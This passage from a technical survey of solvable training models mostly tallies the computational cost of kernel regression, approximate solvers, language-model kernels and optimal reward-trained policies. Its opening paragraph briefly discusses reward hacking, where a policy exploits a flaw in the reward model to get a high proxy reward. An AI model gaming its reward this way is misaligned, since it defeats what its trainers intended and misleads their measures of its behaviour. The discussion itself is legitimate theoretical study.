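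Reward training differs most from the experiments, which all concern classifiers with fixed labels and random starting weights. A language model starts reward training with pretrained weights, so the relevant prior would be a distribution around those weights, and nobody has measured volumes there. The policy also learns from answers it generates itself, so it may never come across a flaw in the reward. Drawing weights at random and keeping those with a high expected reward would include policies that exploit such a flaw. In the three-answer example of the previous section, a random draw conditioned on a near-maximal proxy reward would give the hack immediately, whereas gradient flow reaches it only after very long training.

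## What it costs to find the solutions

A formula for the result of training is useful only if we can evaluate it. This takes a fraction of a second for some solvable models and far longer than training a network for others. For a few, including the randomly sampled finite networks of the previous section, no known method gives an exact answer in a reasonable time.

### Counting operations

Solving a linear regression exactly usually takes less computation than gradient descent. Least squares with n examples and d features takes about nd² operations to form XᵀX and d³/3 to solve the resulting equations. With 100,000 examples and 1,000 features, that is about 10^11 operations, about the same as 250 steps of gradient descent at 4nd operations each. Gradient descent often needs more steps than that. If the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX is 1,000 times the smallest, the error in the slowest direction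 takes about 2,300 steps to fall by a factor of ten.

When features outnumber examples, ridge regression can solve n equations instead of d. Lavie and colleagues point to a matrix identity that makes the two versions equivalent. For ridge regression it reads

(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹.

The matrix XXᵀ on the right contains the inner product of every pair of examples, so it is a kernel matrix. An infinitely wide network has infinitely many features, so only the right-hand version is usable. Storing the matrix takes n² numbers, and solving the equations exactly takes about n³/3 operations.

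The table compares this with training a fully connected network of 10 million weights for 100 passes over the data, where each pass takes about six operations per weight for each example.

| Examples | Memory for kernel matrix | Operations to solve | Operations to train the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 20 GB | 4 × 10^13 | 3 × 10^14 |
| 1,000,000 | 8 TB | 3 × 10^17 | 6 × 10^15 |
| 5,000,000 | 200 TB | 4 × 10^19 | 3 × 10^16 |

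The formula takes less computation than the network for up to about 134,000 examples, and more beyond that. At 10^13 operations per second, roughly the double-precision speed of one data-centre GPU, the three solves would take 4 seconds, 9 hours and 48 days.

### Filling in the kernel matrix

These counts leave out computing the kernel values, which takes most of the computation for image networks. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) gave the first efficient exact method for convolutional networks. If the network averages over the whole image before its output, the method compares every pixel of one image with every pixel of the other at every layer. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 1,024 pixels each, which makes about 1.25 billion pairs of images and a million pairs of pixels for each. Ten layers therefore require about 10^16 comparisons,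 about 300 times the number of operations in the solve.

Measured times are correspondingly long. *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used about 1,000 GPU hours on each of two image data sets, a total that covers several depths and kinds of pooling. *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (Adlam, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports around 300 GPU hours for a single strong kernel on CIFAR-10. A simple kernel based only on the distance between images takes less than a minute, but its test error is about 40%, compared with 10% for the strong kernel.

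A convolutional network that uses a billion operations to classify an image needs about three billion to train on it once. A hundred passes over CIFAR-10 would take 25 minutes at the speed assumed above, or perhaps a few hours on a GPU that runs well below its peak. Classifying a new image with the trained kernel is also slow, because it means comparing the image with all 50,000 training images. If the whole matrix takes 300 GPU hours, each comparison takes somewhat less than a millisecond, so classifying one image takes about half a minute.

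The computation a kernel requires also makes it hard to train on shifted, flipped or recoloured copies of each image. Engineers routinely do this with networks, where it adds almost no computation per step. But a kernel has to be computed for every pair of images, so 20 times as many images means 400 times as many pairs. Adlam and colleagues used such copies with a kernel by spreading the work over many machines, and reached 91.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They list 96.0% for a finite network of the corresponding type.

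Symmetry can remove some of this computation. Li and colleagues prove that, for kernels that don't change when both images are flipped, averaging the kernel over an image and its mirror image gives the same predictions as adding all the mirror images to the training set. The averaged kernel matrix has a quarter as many entries as the matrix for the enlarged training set, and solving the system takes an eighth as many operations.

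Each candidate architecture needs its own kernel matrix, so researchers compare architectures on small samples. Arora and colleagues found that kernels computed on 2,000 images, which need 1/625 as many pairs as the full data, were a good guide to which architectures did well on the full data. Adlam and colleagues ran 1,000 trials on 2,000 examples to choose a kernel for predicting how mutations affect a viral protein. The kernel they chose beat the best previously reported method on three of six versions of that task, which had between 82,000 and 284,000 examples. The computation may be worthwhile for data sets of this size where nobody has yet found a very good network.

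### Approximate solvers and their errors

The most faithful way to save operations is to keep the kernel matrix and solve the equations approximately. Conjugate gradients, an iterative method, improves on gradient descent by choosing each new direction so that it does not undo earlier progress. In the example with eigenvalues that differ by a factor of 1,000, it needs about 50 steps, compared with 2,300 for gradient descent. Each step on a kernel matrix takes about 2n² operations, so 100 steps with a million examples take 2 × 10^14 operations, compared with 3 × 10^17 for an exact solution. The remaining error can be measured by substituting the current answer into the equations and checking how far the two sides differ.

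Neural kernels are a hard case for this method because their eigenvalues span many orders of magnitude. Adlam and colleagues found that they had to precondition the equations, which means transforming them so that the eigenvalues lie closer together. They solved systems with up to five million examples this way. Because the matrices are symmetric, they needed to store only half of each one, which took about 100 TB for the largest.

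Other methods need less computation because they replace the matrix with an approximation. Some build it from a subset of r examples. Others split the data into blocks of r examples and ignore or simplify the connections between blocks. With 1.6 million examples and r = 50,000, there are 32 blocks, and solving them separately takes about a thousandth of the operations needed for the full matrix. All these methods improved as r grew, but even at r = 50,000 their test errors were clearly higher than with conjugate gradients.

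Rounding errors can also make the solution inaccurate. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, by Lee (2020), reports that floating-point precision limits a kernel's performance once the data set passes a critical size. Suppose the ith eigenvalue is proportional to 1/i². Single precision has a relative rounding error of about 6 × 10^−8, so rounding noise exceeds the eigenvalues after about the 4,000th. In double precision, this happens only after about the 95 millionth. Adding a small ridge penalty stabilizes the calculation, as Li and colleagues did in single precision, but the penalty also prevents the regression from learning the weakest modes.

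Another approach avoids the n × n matrix by giving each input m features whose inner products approximate the kernel. The problem then becomes ordinary regression, which takes about nm² operations. With a million examples and 8,192 features, that is about 7 × 10^13 operations, one five-thousandth as many as the exact solve. Zandieh, Han and colleagues built such features in *Scaling Neural Tangent Kernels via Sketching and Random Features* (2021) by approximating the kernel with polynomials and randomly compressing the result.

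| Method on CIFAR-10 | Features | Time | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact kernel | – | over 1,000,000 s | 70.47% |
| Compressed polynomials | 4,096 | 780 s | 67.58% |
| Compressed polynomials | 8,192 | 1,870 s | 70.46% |
| Compressed polynomials | 16,384 | 5,160 s | 72.06% |
| Gradients of a random finite network | 42,816 | 580 s | 65.21% |

The approximation matched the exact kernel's accuracy in a five-hundredth of the time and then exceeded it. Zandieh and colleagues suggest that the approximation acts as useful regularisation. If so, the higher accuracy helps an engineer but is a problem for a theorist who wants to know what an infinitely wide network would do, because the approximate kernel no longer gives exactly that network's predictions.

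The theorem lets the user choose the relative error ε of each kernel value, but the bound on running time grows roughly as ε^(−6.7), so halving the error could take about 100 times as long. The method covers fully connected and convolutional networks but does not directly apply to transformers.

### The kernel of a language model

Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, so its kernel is computed from that model's gradients rather than from an infinite-width formula. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues write the linearised solution, with squared error, as a weighted sum of kernel values. This is the same form as for a small network, but it is much harder to evaluate for a large one. For a model with 125 million weights, the gradient for one example takes up 0.5 GB in single precision, and the gradients for 50,000 examples take up 25 TB. Computing all their inner products takes about 3 × 10^17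 operations, as many as solving a kernel regression with a million examples.

That is the requirement for a single output. A model that gives a probability to each of 50,000 possible next tokens has 50,000 outputs, each with its own gradient. Experimenters therefore have to choose a few quantities that matter, such as the difference in log-probability between two answers.

Researchers can also reduce the number of weights. Fine-tuning with LoRA might train only 300,000 weights in a model of this size, which cuts each gradient to 1.2 MB and the whole set to 60 GB. The kernel for LoRA training differs from the kernel for training all the weights, but Rahimi Afzal and colleagues report that Malladi and co-authors have bounded the difference. Researchers can also use fewer examples. The condition numbers in the section on fine-tuning came from 32 examples, but a kernel on 32 examples can only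 summarise a task, not predict the outcome of training on thousands.

Random projection keeps all the examples and weights but compresses each gradient to k random combinations of its entries. The cosine between two compressed gradients differs from the true one by about 1/√k, or 0.011 for k = 8,192. This is accurate enough to tell similar examples from dissimilar ones. But in subliminal learning, the average cosine between the relevant gradients was only 0.0075, so a projection of this size would hide the effect in any single comparison. Reducing the error to a tenth of that cosine would take about 1.8 million combinations.

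### Average errors and full training paths

Predicting the average test error takes much less computation than finding the trained function. For kernel regression, the prediction requires the kernel's eigenvalues, the target's coefficients and the constant k, which solves an equation given in the section on kernels. One side of that equation is the number of examples and the other falls as k rises, so a computer can find k by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. With a million eigenvalues and 50 halvings, this takes about 10^8 operations, or a fraction of a second. The same eigenvalues can be used for every sample size.

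Real data requires first estimating the eigenvalues from a sample of n inputs, which takes several times n³ operations. The size of the sample also limits what the theory can predict. The example kernel from earlier sections has ten modes with eigenvalue 1 and a thousand with eigenvalue 0.001. A sample of 500 inputs yields only 500 eigenvalues, with about ten near 1 and the other 490 averaging about 0.002. For k = 0.1, the equation with these estimates gives 18.9 training examples, almost the same as the correct 19.0. But for 510 training examples and no ridge penalty, the equation has no positive solution for k, because each of the 500 eigenvalues contributes less than 1 to the sum, which therefore stays below 500.

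The large-size limit also introduces an error, which is often small. In the linear regressions used to study model collapse, the exact noise error for d features and T examples is d/(T − d − 1) in units of the noise variance, while the limit gives d/(T − d). The two formulas give 0.1000 and 0.0999 for 100 features and 1,101 examples, but 1.00 and 0.91 for 10 features and 21 examples.

Describing the whole course of training can take little computation or a great deal. A deep linear network with aligned starting weights needs one singular value decomposition, after which a formula gives each mode at any time. A teacher–student model needs 15 equations when the teacher and student have three neurons each, and about 1.5 million when they have 1,000 each.

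Solving the equations takes more memory and computation when they depend on the history of training. *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* uses correlation and response functions, each of which has a value for every pair of time steps. Storing one such function in double precision takes 8 MB for 1,000 steps and 80 GB for 100,000. The number of operations typically grows with the cube of the number of steps. Similar theories for nonlinear networks that learn features need a table of these values for every pair of training inputs in every layer, so 100 inputs and 1,000 steps take 80 GB per layer. Training the network itself requires storing only the current weights.

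Longer time steps shrink the tables but increase the error. In the first section's example of a single weight that approaches 1.4, the exact value at time 0.4 is 0.885. Steps of 0.1 give 0.957 and steps of 0.05 give 0.919, so halving the step roughly halves the error but makes the table four times as large.

### Problems with no efficient exact solution

Finding the best weights of even a tiny network can be intractable. Blum and Rivest proved in 1988 that deciding whether a network with two hidden neurons and one output neuron can fit a given training set is NP-complete when each neuron outputs only 0 or 1. No known algorithm solves every such problem in time polynomial in its size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. With ten inputs and 100 examples in general position, one neuron can divide the examples in about 3.5 × 10^13 ways, so there are about 6 × 10^26 combinations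 to check for two neurons.

In practice, people use gradient descent, which has no worst-case guarantee. Lavie and colleagues cite proofs that gradient descent reaches the lowest loss, or close to it, in polynomial time for some networks with far more weights than training examples. These proofs don't contradict Blum and Rivest, whose network is too small to fit most data sets. The proofs require conditions on the network's width, the step size and the separation of the data, but networks often train well even when those conditions fail.

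Drawing a random network that fits the data is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists. Drawing weights until a network fits takes 1/P(S) draws on average, where P(S) is the chance that a single draw fits all the data. If a network that fits all the examples so far has a 99% chance of fitting the next one, fitting 10,000 examples would take about 4 × 10^43 draws. Methods that move randomly through the space of weights can be much faster, but it is hard to tell when they have run long enough.

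Taking the network's width to infinity gives a Gaussian process, which removes the need for the search. If the labels are treated as numbers to match, conditioning on them takes the same n³/3 operations as kernel regression. Conditioning only on each output having the correct sign is harder. The arcsine formula in the previous section handles two inputs and a similar one handles three, but nobody knows a general formula of this kind for more, so researchers approximate. Replacing a finite network with an infinite one adds a further error, whose size is usually unknown for large networks.

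The optimal reward-trained policy is hard to compute because of its normalising sum Z. With 100,000 possible tokens in each of 100 positions, the sum runs over 10^500 answers. Z is also the average of exp(r/b) over the reference policy's answers, so it can be estimated from a sample, but the sample may need to be very large because very rare answers dominate the average. If the reward is Gaussian with variance 1, an estimate with a typical error of 10% takes about 5,400 answers at b = 0.5 and 7 × 10^12 at b = 0.2.

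Many calculations don't need Z. It cancels from the ratio of two answers' probabilities, so some methods can train on comparisons without computing it. If the reward has a known upper limit, one can also sample exactly from the optimal policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, the sampler draws an answer from the reference policy, keeps it with probability exp((r − 1)/b), and otherwise draws again. At b = 0.1, this takes at most about 22,000 draws on average. At b = 0.02, the average could be as high as 5 × 10^21, so the method is practical only when the penalty is fairly strong.

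### The cost of a derivation

Small changes to a model can require a new derivation. Arora and colleagues needed separate formulas for convolutional networks with and without pooling, and they left batch normalisation and residual layers, both standard in practice, as open problems. Changing the data distribution can also require a new derivation. The linear network with whitened inputs has a one-line solution, but solving the case where the variance differs in a single direction took a separate paper.

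The results are also hard to collect and check. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* gives a formula for the kernel of a two-layer ReLU network. One of the paper's authors had copied the formula from another paper. A reader found a mistake in the printed formula and a possible way to simplify it. The author agreed and, after checking part of the derivation, complained that it was "spread out over three papers".

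Software now does part of this work. Greg Yang found a mechanical way to derive the kernel for many architectures, and the Neural Tangents library computes kernels for a wide range of them. AI systems could do more of the work, since a short simulation can often show when a formula they derive for the average error is wrong. Simulations are a weaker check on claims about limits they cannot reach.

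Theorists often get a result sooner by using methods they can't yet justify. In 1988 the physicist Elizabeth Gardner used the replica method to calculate how many random examples a perceptron can fit. The method comes from the physics of disordered magnets and includes a step with no rigorous basis. Shcherbina and Tirozzi proved her formula 15 years later. For neural tangent kernels, a proof came sooner. Arora and colleagues describe the original argument by Jacot and colleagues as slightly heuristic, and they proved a version for networks of large but finite width a year after it appeared.

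Rigorous bounds can be far too pessimistic. For a network with L hidden layers, the theorem of Arora and colleagues requires a width of order L⁶/ε⁴ to bring the kernel at the start of training within about (L + 1)ε of its limit. With L = 3 and ε = 0.1, that is about seven million neurons per layer, before constants and logarithms. Yet experiments described in the section on kernels found that predictions were informative at a width of 50. Simon and colleagues describe a field that puts accurate average-case predictions ahead of rigorous worst-case bounds. This makes results easier to obtain, but experiments are then needed to establish where they hold.

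The table summarises how much computing it takes to find the solutions. It uses n for the number of training examples, d for features of the data, m for random features, P for trainable weights and T for time steps.

| Model class | Cost of the solution | Usual approximation | Error it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear and ridge regression | nd² + d³/3 operations | Large-size formula for the average error | 0.1% for d = 100 and n = 1,101; 9% for d = 10 and n = 21 |
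| Kernel regression | n² kernel values; n³/3 operations | Conjugate gradients, or a smaller substitute matrix | Measurable for conjugate gradients; higher test error for the substitutes tested |
| Random-feature models | nm² + m³/3 operations | Using them in place of a kernel | About 1/√m in each kernel value |
| Linearised language model | About n²P operations per output | Projecting each gradient to k numbers | About 1/√k in each cosine |
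| Deep linear networks | One matrix decomposition if aligned; memory of order T² from random weights | Longer time steps | Roughly proportional to the step |
| Teacher–student models | One equation per overlap between neurons | Limit of very many inputs | Shrinks as inputs are added |
| Randomly sampled networks | 1/P(S) draws on average | Gaussian process | Usually unknown at finite width |
| Optimal reward-trained policy | A sum over every possible answer | Sampling from the reference policy | Grows very quickly as the penalty weakens |
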